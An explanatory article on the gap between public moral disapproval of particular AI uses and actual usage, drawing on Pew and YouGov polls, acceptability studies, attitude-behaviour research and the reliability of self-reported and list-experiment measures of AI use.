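# Public Moral Disapproval of AI Uses Compared with Actual Use

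## What does it mean to disapprove of a use of AI and use it anyway?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs that write, draw and converse on request came into wide public use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. People use them to look things up and to do office work. They also use them as friends or romantic partners, to write school essays, and to make pictures and songs, all uses that many people object to. Pollsters have measured the objections, and both pollsters and companies have measured the use, but the two sets of figures can be hard to reconcile. The term "disapproval-use gap" here means that a use is more common than the level of disapproval would suggest. Whether such a gap means that people act against their own judgement depends on what the pollsters asked, how use was counted, and whether the objectors and the users are the same people.

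*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In the survey, 49% said they use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% said they do so daily. Asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to be positive, 40% negative, and 31% equally positive and negative, while 13% were not sure. People were a little less pessimistic about their own lives, where 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

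The Next Web (2026) quoted Jeffrey Gottfried, the report's lead author, as saying of Americans, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it". That is right about the country as a whole, but the national totals are not enough to show that it is true of individuals, because the Americans who use chatbots and those who are sceptical of them could be largely different people.

### Disapproval, worry, dislike and the wish for a ban

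Moral disapproval is the judgement that a use of AI is wrong. Polls often mix it with worry, the expectation that something will turn out badly. A mother may worry about her son talking to a chatbot all evening without thinking he is doing anything wrong. Disapproval also differs from personal dislike, since someone who finds AI-made songs dull may have no complaint against the people who enjoy them. Wanting a use banned is a separate view, about the law. Most people think it is wrong to lie to a friend but would not want the police involved. Someone else might want to keep children away from AI companions (products designed for ongoing friendship, emotional support or romance with an AI character) purely as a precaution, with no objection to adults using them.

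Some kinds of disapproval conflict with use much more than others. A person who worries about AI's effect on society may use a chatbot to tidy up spreadsheets, since giving it up would inconvenience her and do almost nothing for society. A person who dislikes chatbots may use one because her job more or less requires it. A student might vote to ban AI from coursework and use it until the ban arrives, since abstaining alone would only put him behind his classmates. None of these people is inconsistent. Someone who thinks her own use is wrong and does it anyway is in a different position, and most readers have her in mind when they hear that people condemn AI and still use it.

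Pew's national figures reveal little about people who morally disapprove of a use of AI and use it anyway. The item on AI's impact over 20 years measures worry or its absence. So do the items showing that 63% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly and 71% think its growing use will make their personal information less secure. Gottfried and colleagues did measure something like dislike among chatbot users. A quarter of users said they enjoy chatbots "not too much" or not at all, 22% thought chatbots hurt their creativity, and 15% thought chatbots hurt their relationships with other people. These people use the chatbots they complain about, so their answers show a tension within individuals, though not a moral one.

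Pew released no questions from this survey about whether a use of AI is wrong or should be illegal. It offered non-users five possible reasons for staying away, and moral objection was not among them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, followed by privacy (54%), doubts about accuracy (45%) and not knowing how to use a chatbot (29%). Only 3% called fear of other people's judgement a major reason, and another 11% called it a minor one. Other pollsters have asked whether particular uses are acceptable, which comes much closer to disapproval in the strict sense.

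### Ever used, used regularly, share of all activity

Adoption means actual use, and estimates of it depend heavily on the measure. The loosest measure is whether a person has ever used something. Regular use is narrower. In Pew's 2026 survey, 49% of adults use chatbots, but 31% of those users do so less often than several times a week. Wording matters too. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults had. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up could honestly answer no to the second question, so the rise from 33% to 49% probably understates the growth, if anything.

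The loosest measure also creates misleading gaps between disapproval and use. Suppose a man tried a companion app two years ago, felt ashamed of it and deleted it. He now counts as someone who disapproves of AI companions and has used one, although his conduct today matches his judgement.

A company that can see its own chatbot traffic can report the share of all activity that a use makes up, which can differ widely from the share of people who use a chatbot that way. Pew found that 8% of chatbot users (4% of all adults) ever use a chatbot for companionship. If those people send as many messages as everyone else and spend a tenth of them on companionship, it accounts for 0.8% of all messages. If they send five times as many messages as other users and spend half of them on companionship, it accounts for about 15%. These message rates are invented, but they show that the share of people can't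 be reliably inferred from the share of traffic, or the reverse. People may also answer survey questions about their chatbot use untruthfully.

### Where a gap can come from

The simplest explanation is that the people who object to a use of AI are not the people who use it. If retired teachers condemn AI-written essays and students hand them in, the two groups disagree, but nobody is necessarily acting against their own beliefs. Some of Pew's group figures fit this explanation. Asian adults (Pew interviewed only English speakers) use chatbots most, at 70%, and are the least likely to expect harm to society, at 24%. Women are more pessimistic than men and less likely to use chatbots every day. The figures by age do not fit. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and most likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48%). Among those aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots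 and 35% expect harm. Group averages cannot show whether the same people object to AI and use it, since the young pessimists might be the ones who don't use chatbots.

The gap can also exist within one person, who condemns a use of AI but engages in it anyway. The word "hypocrisy" usually refers to this within-person gap, although guilt, habit, pressure from others or a belief that one's own case is an exception would also produce it.

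People may also encounter AI output they never asked for. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10% did not know whether they had. Someone who looks up a recipe and finds a summary at the top of the page has not chosen to use AI. Much contact with AI may be of this kind, or at least happen outside chatbots. In the same survey, 36% of adults believed they interact with AI several times a day or more, while 16% used a chatbot that often. Counting all such contact as adoption will produce a gap between disapproval and use even if everyone who objects to AI avoids it whenever they can.

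### How much two percentages can establish

Two national percentages, one for disapproval and one for use, are compatible with very different amounts of overlap. Call the share of people who disapprove *d* and the share who use *u*. The share who do both cannot be larger than either group, so it is at most the smaller of *d* and *u*. It also has a floor. Adding *d* and *u* counts the people who do both twice, so the share who do at least one of the two is *d* + *u* minus the overlap. That share cannot exceed 100%, which means that the overlap must be at least *d* + *u* − 1, or zero if that number is negative. In symbols:

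max(0, *d* + *u* − 1) ≤ share doing both ≤ min(*d*, *u*)

If 60% of adults disapproved of chatbots and 49% used them, the share doing both could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. At the low end, 51% of adults would disapprove and abstain, 40% would use chatbots without disapproving, and 9% would do both. At the high end, every user would disapprove, so nearly half of adults would be acting against their own judgement. A poll that published only the two totals would report the same results in either case. If 30% disapproved and 40% used chatbots, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, so the totals would not establish that even one person did both.

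The same arithmetic works on Pew's real figures, with worry in the place of disapproval.

| Attitude | Share holding it | Share using chatbots | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval (invented example) | 60% | 49% | 9% | 49% |
| Disapproval (invented example) | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| AI will make my personal information less secure | 71% | 49% | 20% | 49% |
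| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 49% | 12% | 49% |
| AI will be bad for society | 40% | 49% | 0% | 40% |
| AI will be bad for society (adults under 30) | 48% | 66% | 14% | 48% |

Gottfried's remark about individuals does have some support. At least 20% of American adults, and so at least two in five chatbot users, use chatbots while expecting AI to make their personal data less safe. Some adults under 30 must also use chatbots while expecting AI to do society more harm than good, because the shares of that age group who do each add up to more than 100%, even allowing for the margin of error of 4.3 points on each figure. The national totals are too low to establish the same overlap among adults as a whole.

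The floor also gives one strict meaning to the phrase "more common than the level of disapproval would lead one to expect". If everyone who disapproved abstained, the share of people who use AI in this way could not exceed the share who do not disapprove. The floor is the amount by which use exceeds that share. A better answer needs only one more number, the share of disapprovers who are also users, which any pollster can measure by asking the same respondents both questions.

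### What psychologists already knew about attitudes and behaviour

Researchers found long ago that people's answers and actions diverge. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) describes a famous case from the early 1930s, a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people in the United States. The sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled the country with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and camps they visited refused them service. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. More than 90% of those who replied said no.

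LaPiere's study has obvious weaknesses. The person who filled in the form may not have been the person at the desk, and the presence of a white companion may have changed how the staff behaved. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers have also misread the study. On their account, an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere exposed a mismatch between that tendency and the answers on a questionnaire. He was challenging the assumption that a mailed questionnaire reveals how someone will treat two polite, well-dressed customers in person. Readers of a poll about "AI companions" in the abstract could easily make the same assumption.

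In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies, on subjects from race to breastfeeding, that had measured both attitudes and behaviour. Some found correlations between the two as high as 0.60, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Most of the correlations were low, though, and he concluded that attitudes would more often than not have little or no connection with what people do. Frymier and Nadler report that critics replied that he had relied mainly on laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory the link could be strong. For instance, what voters thought of candidates was closely related to how they voted. Researchers gradually moved from asking whether attitudes predict behaviour to asking when they do.

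The most useful answer for reading AI polls comes from Ajzen and Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977). It argues that every attitude and every behaviour has an action, a target, a context and a time. The research it reviewed found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched closely on at least the action and the target. A study of 244 women by Davidson and Jaccard, which Frymier and Nadler describe, shows how much this matters. The researchers measured several of the women's attitudes and then recorded who used birth control pills over the following two years. Pill use correlated at only 0.083 with attitude to birth control in general, 0.323 with attitude to the pill, 0.525 with attitude to using the pill, and 0.572 with attitude to using it in the next two years.

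By this standard, Pew's two headline questions are badly matched. One is about the effect of all kinds of AI on society over the next 20 years, and the other is about the respondent's own current use of chatbots. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle predicts a weak link between the answers, so a weak link doesn't show that anyone is being inconsistent. Even a question about a particular use can be a poor match for behavior. "Is it wrong for students to hand in AI-written essays?" is about other people's conduct, and a student may answer it differently than she would a question about handing in one AI-written paragraph herself, on a Sunday night, for a course she does not care about.

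Later evidence showed a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker had found. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found that attitudes substantially predict future behaviour, and do so better when people hold them with certainty, when they stay stable over time and when they come from direct experience. The last condition is particularly relevant to AI companions, since people who have never opened a companion app must form their opinion of it from news stories and hearsay. Kraus also found higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, possibly because respondents adjust their answers to make them consistent. If so, a survey that asks the same people about both their views and their use would understate the within-person gap.

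A larger analysis, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), covered 797 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour when difficulty and social pressure were average. Greater pressure or difficulty weakened the link. The average can be used to make a rough estimate for the invented country above, where 60% disapprove and 49% use. If disapproval and use were unrelated, about 29% of adults would do both. If disapproval discouraged use as strongly as a typical attitude affects a typical behaviour, about 19% would do both. Nearly a third of the people who disapproved would then be users, and explaining this would not require anything unusual about AI.

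## Which uses of AI do people say are wrong, and why?

Pew asked mostly about AI in general, but learning which uses people object to requires asking about each use separately. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did so for 100 uses in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. Their 589 participants were US residents on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the country in sex, age and political affiliation.

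The list began as 113 suggestions from AI researchers in Sweden. After a trial with 120 people, the team dropped vague items and uses that people would object to even without AI, such as academic dishonesty, and wrote new ones to fill the gaps. Half of the final hundred are things a person might do, such as asking AI for relationship advice, and half are things an organisation might do, such as grading student work without human review. The list doesn't cover handing in an AI-written essay, or AI-made pictures, music or fiction.

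Each participant saw 12 uses, drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational half. They first rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with a statement about their own experience, such as "I personally do this". Then they ticked which of five qualities they thought each use had. Finally, they rated each use from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. About 70 people rated each use, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two averages means little.

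The averages covered most of the scale. Thanking an AI assistant scored highest (6.01), and using AI for office tasks such as drafting emails was close behind (5.88). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs scored lowest (1.31). Some private acts scored almost as low. A romantic relationship with an AI robot scored 1.89, about the same as letting a robot operate on a patient with no human doctor in the room (1.90).

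### Unnatural, dishonest or risky

The five qualities were whether a use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, and reduces accountability. Eriksson and colleagues tested 12 candidates in the trial and kept the five that best predicted people's judgements.

People object to different uses of AI for different reasons. Of those who rated a romance with an AI that communicates by voice or text, 91% called it unnatural and 19% called it dishonest. The nearest item to AI-written coursework was letting AI choose your thesis topic, which 13% called unnatural and 61% called dishonest. Only 2% thought it was dishonest to rely on AI for medical advice without a human professional, but 88% thought it was risky.

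The team then estimated how much each quality counts. For the 40 personal uses, leaving aside items about how people treat AI itself, their equation is:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.04 × risk − 0.11 × reduced accountability

The equation uses the share of raters who ticked each quality, from 0 to 1. For the voice-or-text romance, it predicts a rating of 2.36, and the actual rating was 2.11. For relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis, it predicts 4.21, and the actual rating was 4.25. Most raters (58%) thought emotional support from AI was unnatural too, but 62% saw some benefit in it, compared with 23% for the romance. This difference in perceived benefit accounts for more than half of the gap between the two predictions. Reduced accountability barely matters for personal uses but matters much more for organisations,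 where people worry about who is responsible for an automated decision.

### How much the five qualities explain

Eriksson and colleagues had predicted that the five qualities would account for at least half of the variance in average acceptability ratings across the uses. To test this, they fitted an equation to 99 uses, predicted the rating of the hundredth, and repeated this until they had left out each use once (leave-one-out cross-validation). The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance, compared with 69.6% when the equation included only risk and benefit.

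The 91.4% is for ratings averaged over about 70 people, and averaging removes most personal differences. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the qualities account for roughly a third of the variation in individual ratings. The qualities are therefore a good guide to which uses a national sample will rate badly, but they predict any one person's opinion poorly.

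Cross-validation also cannot correct for the same people having supplied both the qualities and the acceptability ratings, minutes apart. Someone who has already decided that AI romance is wrong may tick "risky" and "unnatural" to express that disapproval, in which case the qualities would not explain it.

The team's stricter test addresses this problem. For each use, they separated the raters who found it unacceptable from those who found it acceptable, calculated how often each group ticked each quality, and averaged the two groups with equal weight. Suppose 80 of 100 raters object to a use, and half of them call it dishonest, as do a tenth of the 20 who accept it. The ordinary score for dishonesty is 42%. If only 20 objected and 80 accepted, and each group ticked dishonesty at the same rate as before, the score would fall to 18%. The equal-weight score is 30% in both cases because it doesn't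 depend on how many raters object. With these scores, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance.

The true strength of the explanation probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%. The strict test discards some information, because a use that nearly everyone condemns has only a handful of defenders, and their ticks get half the weight. But the two camps agreed reasonably well about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20). Benefit has the largest weight in the equation for personal uses, so the strongest predictor is also the one where it is most plausible that people judged first and found reasons later. Neither version of the test can show that changing people's view of a quality would change their verdict, and all the data come from one country at one time.

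### Rules and consequences

Risk and benefit concern the consequences of using AI, while dishonesty and unnaturalness seem more like objections to the act itself. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Why (not) use AI?* by letting people give reasons in their own words. They recruited 197 people, also through Prolific. About half judged five AI systems that would take over a job (telemarketer, benefits interviewer, IT support specialist, elementary school teacher and lawyer), and the rest judged five health tools, from a recipe adviser to a source of medical advice. Participants said whether each system should be developed, finished a sentence explaining why, described what would change their minds, and said whether they would use it.

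The researchers sorted the explanations with a language model, after checking its labels against human ones. Cost-benefit reasoning weighs outcomes, such as giving more people access to medical advice. Rule-based reasoning appeals to something right or wrong in the act itself, as when one participant wrote that "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral." Cost-benefit reasoning was more common for all ten systems. For the IT specialist, 91% of explanations used only cost-benefit reasoning and 8% used only rule-based reasoning. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two systems that the fewest people wanted developed.

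After adjusting for other features of the answers, people who reasoned by rules were about 23 percentage points less likely to approve of developing a system. They were also more confident in their answers. People who reasoned by costs and benefits were about 16 points more likely to approve. These results don't show that reasoning by rules makes people disapprove of AI, because participants gave their verdict before their reasons, and people who dislike a system but have no particular harm in mind may just write "it's just wrong".

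The two kinds of reasoning are also hard to separate. In discussing rule-based reasoning, Mun and colleagues quote the objection "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly", but this is a claim about what helps children learn, which a trial could disprove. Someone who objects for this reason might change their mind if AI teachers turned out to work well. When participants were asked what would change their minds, only about 7% of answers named no condition. But the form had everyone complete a sentence like "should be developed if...", which encourages people to name a condition. A better test is to ask people directly whether they would still object if the use proved safe and beneficial, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did in their study of moralization.

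### Do people do the things they rate as unacceptable?

On average, people accept the AI uses they have experience with, according to Eriksson and colleagues. A use that people disapprove of but still engage in therefore has to be an exception. The correlation between average experience with a use and its average acceptability was between 0.68 and 0.73 for personal uses, for organisational uses and for ways of treating AI. Individuals followed the same pattern. For a typical personal use, the correlation between a rater's own experience and their acceptability rating was 0.34.

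Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people adopt the uses they find acceptable, then accept them more with experience. Some of the correlation may instead reflect availability. Hardly anyone could have used a robot to look after a baby, whatever they thought of the idea, and such uses score low on both acceptance and use. There is also evidence against a simple loop. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 people each, representative of the Swiss population, one before ChatGPT's launch and one after. Public acceptance of AI in decision-making fell between the surveys, even as generative AI spread rapidly. Users there may still be more accepting than non-users.

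The experience ratings are also a crude substitute for usage data, because they record agreement with a statement rather than how often anyone did something. Participants gave "I personally do this" an average of 1.42 for enhancing their minds by physically merging with AI, which practically nobody has done, so an average of 1.4 may mean no real use at all. The lowest averages are a little more informative. The voice-or-text romance averaged 1.14, so if "agree" counts as 4, at most about 5% of raters agreed that they had such a relationship, though some may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

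Within those limits, the published averages can show which uses are exceptions. The best-fitting straight line through the 40 personal uses predicts an experience rating of 0.77 plus 0.235 times the acceptability rating. The table compares that prediction with the actual rating for the items closest to companionship, education and creative work, and for medical advice, which stands out.

| Personal use | Acceptability (1–7) | Experience (1–5) | Experience predicted from acceptability |
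|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Sexual relationship with an AI robot | 1.99 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Romantic relationship with an AI by voice or text | 2.11 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Making an AI version of yourself to talk to others after your death | 2.42 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Relying on AI for medical advice without a professional | 2.98 | 2.20 | 1.47 |
| Letting AI choose your thesis topic | 2.99 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
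| Relying on an AI psychologist as your main mental health support | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Using AI for a more attractive dating profile | 3.23 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 2.13 | 1.77 |
| Using AI to improve your writing style in all personal messages | 5.21 | 2.90 | 1.99 |

Of 40 personal uses, writing help, medical advice and emotional support most exceed the level of use that their acceptability would suggest. The popularity of writing help is unsurprising because people approve of it and it is easy and useful. Emotional support falls just on the acceptable side of neutral. Of the three, people on average disapprove only of medical advice. They condemn AI romance much more strongly, and its experience ratings are slightly lower than predicted.

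Judgements of AI companions depend heavily on which relationship a researcher describes. Emotional support from an AI scored about two points higher than romance with one, so responses to a survey about "AI companions" in general could reflect either judgement. People were also fairly comfortable with deleting a companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed", which scored 4.75.

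The pattern in education is less clear. Use of AI to choose a thesis topic is close to the predicted level. Grading student work without human review is rated less acceptable than the average organisational use (3.23 against 3.50), and people report slightly more experience with it (1.94 against 1.82). But students have no say in whether their teacher grades with AI, so this slightly higher experience doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is acting against their principles.

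### Unacceptable, or not to be allowed?

In January 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,133 US adult citizens whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do 15 things (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). In April, it asked 1,082 people the same question, showing each person 10 of the 15 (*AI Usage*, 2026).

Opposition was strongest to sexually explicit and self-harm content. In January, 92% of respondents would not allow AI tools to generate sexually explicit content of children, 89% would not allow such content of real adults without their consent, and 88% would not allow AI tools to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. Opposition was lower for uses closer to everyday ones, with 63% against allowing realistic images of public figures and 49% against allowing personalised legal advice. Only investment advice had more supporters (40%) than opponents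 (35%).

Opposition to AI that provides medical information was surprisingly high. YouGov specified that the tool would not give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, so it would offer roughly what a health website or library book does, yet 54% would not allow it and 27% would. For a tool that would give them, opposition was only eight points higher, at 62%. Many respondents may have reacted to the word "medical" without paying much attention to the qualification. Women were more likely than men to oppose AI medical information (61% against 45%), but adults under 30 opposed it at the same rate as the country as a whole.

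The answers hardly moved in three months. Opposition to medical information was 54% again in April, and no item shifted by more than five points. People give the same answer when they get the same question. A different question about a similar use gets a very different answer:

| Question about medical or health advice from AI | Source | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI tools be allowed to provide medical information, without definitive diagnoses? | YouGov, January; YouGov, April | 27% both times | 54% both times |
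| Should a digital medical advice system be developed? | Mun and colleagues | 67% | 33% |
| Would you use such a system? | Mun and colleagues | 62% | 38% |
| Have you ever used AI to get health advice? | YouGov, April | 30% have, 22% would consider it | 42% would not consider it |
| How acceptable is relying on AI for medical advice without a professional? | Eriksson and colleagues | Average 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 7 | (neutral point is 4) |

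Two-thirds of the people who gave YouGov a definite answer would not allow AI to give medical information, but two-thirds of Mun and colleagues' participants wanted a medical advice system developed. The percentages for Mun and colleagues are calculated from their published averages, which count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1.

Wording cannot be the whole explanation. Only 97 people judged the health tools for Mun and colleagues, so their figures could easily be off by nine percentage points, and people who take paid studies online may be unusually accepting of software. Mun's participants also read a description of a product that gives advice before a doctor's visit, and judged it alongside tools for healthy eating. YouGov's respondents saw medical information in a list that included hate speech and instructions for making weapons. That list may have made medical information seem harmless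 by comparison, or suspicious because it was included.

Still, the questions measure different things. Respondents who say a use "should not be allowed" are judging what companies may offer to everybody, including the careless and the desperate, while those who call it "unacceptable" are judging an action. The action that Eriksson and colleagues described was also riskier than YouGov's, because the person relies on AI and consults no professional. Many raters may have meant that the practice is foolish rather than immoral, since 88% called it risky and 2% called it dishonest. None of the five questions in the table uses the word "wrong", and a person could answer them all without saying whether she thinks it is immoral to ask a chatbot about a rash.

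The same question can produce opposite majorities depending on which use of AI it asks about. In April YouGov also asked whether it was "acceptable or unacceptable" for filmmakers to use AI in various ways. Visual effects were acceptable to 63% of respondents, writing the script to 33%, and replacing all the actors to 14%, so no single majority represents the public's view of AI in film. Ajzen and Fishbein's point about matching attitudes to behaviour applies to AI art as much as to AI medicine.

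Comparing the 54% with usage figures from another survey does not show that people use AI in ways they would ban. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of Americans ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, but all of them could belong to the 46% who, in YouGov's polling, did not say that AI tools should be banned from giving medical information. YouGov's April poll is better evidence of overlap because it asked the same people about both subjects. It found that 52% had sought health advice from AI or would consider it, and that 54% would not allow AI tools to give medical information. Taken at face value, those figures mean that at least 6% of adults hold both positions, though sampling error could account for an overlap that small.

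People who do hold both positions may not see a conflict between them. For example, a woman might trust herself to check what a chatbot says about her blood pressure tablets but doubt that her father would check it.

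## How reliable are figures on who uses AI for what?

Pew's finding that 34% of Americans have turned to chatbots about their health depends on people remembering what they asked and being willing to tell a pollster. Most published figures on AI use have the same weakness because they are self-reported. Researchers who distrust the answers can question people indirectly, for example by asking what their friends do. AI companies have logs of the conversations themselves, but these cover only their own products and reveal little about why someone sent a message. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) report in *Underreporting of AI use* that surveys of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. A difference that large can make a gap between disapproval and use appear or disappear.

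### Answers about oneself

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, trace it to three motives. People may fear a penalty, such as a fine or expulsion, or worry about what others will think. They may also dislike admitting something to themselves, which can distort an answer that nobody else will see.

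To measure the bias, Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that checked each person's answer against a record. For disreputable behaviour, nearly all the errors were denials. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax, while few honest taxpayers falsely admitted to it. Self-reported rates of tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating could be less than half the true rates. People were far more truthful about whether they had ever failed a class. The error for AI probably also varies by use, since admitting to a romance with a chatbot may be much more embarrassing than admitting that one tidied up an email. Where employers push their staff to use AI, the bias may even reverse, because workers who avoid it have a reason to say that they use it, as the economist Alex Imas pointed out in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025).

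People misjudge their own AI use even when they have nothing to hide. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the ways they used it for personal questions, then compared their answers with their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through and underestimate how often they asked what to think or do. Having the chatbot make a decision came third in their own rankings but first in their histories. Some of the mismatch may come from participants and software sorting the same message differently, though 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the analysis was accurate.

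Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 ChatGPT users with 24 donated chat histories. The two sets roughly matched on how much people used ChatGPT, but not on what they used it for. The typical history covered four kinds of task, while the typical survey answer covered only two. Both samples are tiny, but they point to the same problem as the 52 histories. Surveys seem to measure the amount of chatbot use better than its purpose, and moral disapproval is nearly always about purpose.

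Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed. Yan (2025), in *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use*, reports that 51% of Americans did not use AI at all for personal activities, based on AmeriSpeak, a panel designed to include people whom online surveys miss. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 63% of a group of paid online study participants said in September 2026 that they used ChatGPT at least weekly. More than a year separates the two figures, and AI use grew in between, but paid online participants are probably also keener on software than the average adult. Eriksson and colleagues recruited from a pool of this kind, so their experience ratings probably overstate experience in the country as a whole.

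### The Chicago students and their peers

Ling, Kale and Imas tested whether social desirability bias lowers reported AI use among students. In an anonymous survey, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates whether they used AI, which systems they used and on how many days a week, and then asked about their peers' use. About 60% of the students said they used AI, while their estimate for their peers was 90%. The most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, and the median answer about their peers was four to five days.

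The survey design relies on students reporting their friends' AI use even when they are too embarrassed to admit their own. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains that self-reported and peer-reported use should agree on average, since respondents and their peers belong to the same population. Imas thinks the true share is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops all over his classroom. If he is right, a third of the students who use AI denied it. That much denial would be unsurprising if the survey had asked about cheating, but it asked about AI use in general, which includes having a chatbot explain a lecture.

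There is good evidence that students have a motive to hide their AI use. When the team asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, they said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of 19 computing students described concealing their AI use from classmates and instructors, in some cases by closing tabs or dimming the screen. If students generally do this, they see only part of one another's AI use, which makes it a little less likely that they overestimate it.

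Students might still overestimate how much their peers use AI. One of the 98 students who offered explanations suggested that a small group of heavy users makes everyone else think the whole campus uses it. The Hechinger Report notes that students often make this mistake about their classmates' drinking, drug use and casual sex. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that questions about peers become unreliable when people systematically misjudge one another, which is known as pluralistic ignorance. The 98 students' explanations cannot rule this out, because a student who wrongly believes that nearly everyone uses AI will naturally conclude that the 40% who said they didn't were lying.

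The wording of the peer question is also a problem. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas has spoken of asking about "a representative friend". If students were answering yes or no about a typical student, the two figures could differ even if everyone were honest and well informed. On a campus where 60% of students use AI, the typical student uses it, and every respondent could correctly say so. The comparison of days per week has a similar flaw, because it uses the most common answer about oneself but the median answer about others.

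Asking for a percentage avoids the problem. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 474 students at a liberal arts college guessed, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. Groups that used it more also guessed higher, so students may be generalising from the people around them. The college and the question both differ from Chicago's, so the lower guess does not show that the Chicago students were wrong. Direct questions do not always produce low figures. About a year after the Chicago survey, 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates told pollsters that they used AI, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026).

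The Chicago study provides strong evidence that many students are ashamed of using AI, but much weaker evidence that 30% of them lied about it. Some probably did lie, and the true share of users was probably above 60%, but the study's design gives no way to tell how far above.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive behaviour is without any respondent admitting to it. Suppose a university wants to know how many of its students have handed in an essay written by AI. It randomly divides a sample of students into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have been to Canada", and each student reports how many apply to them, but not which ones. Their answers average 2.0. The other group reads the same four statements plus "I have handed in an essay that AI wrote", and their answers average 2.2.

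Because students were assigned the lists at random, the harmless statements should apply equally often in both groups. The extra 0.2 therefore comes from the added statement, which raises a student's count by one if it is true of her. An average rise of 0.2 means that it is true of about 20% of students. A student who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether the added statement is true of him, because three of the harmless statements might apply to him.

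A student to whom all five statements apply loses this protection, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies. Bursztyn and colleagues advise choosing harmless statements that seldom go together, such as getting up before six and staying up past midnight. Otherwise, the method's main drawback is that its estimates are less precise. If each harmless statement applies to half the students, independently of the others, and 500 students see each list, the margin of error on the 20% estimate is about 13 points either way. Asking the same 1,000 students directly would give a margin of about 2.5 points, and a list experiment would need roughly 27,000 students to match that.

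Careless answers do more damage because they push the estimate in one direction. Suppose nobody at the university has handed in an AI-written essay, but one student in ten picks a number at random. Those students' answers average 2.0 on the list of four, where they choose from zero to four, and 2.5 on the list of five, where they choose from zero to five. Since they make up a tenth of students, the overall average for the long list comes out 0.05 higher, and the researchers conclude that 5% of students cheated. An error of that size may not matter much for a common behaviour, but for something as rare as a romance with a chatbot it could be as large as the true figure.

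Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and direct questions did better in both. In a study of Ugandan firms, false confessions made up about 18% of reported tax evasion under the list method and 5% under direct questioning, apparently because respondents misunderstood the task. In a study of voter turnout, some respondents gave a plausible number without counting. In comparisons without individual records, lists usually produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions. These higher estimates may contain more mistakes, although researchers often attribute them to more honest answers.

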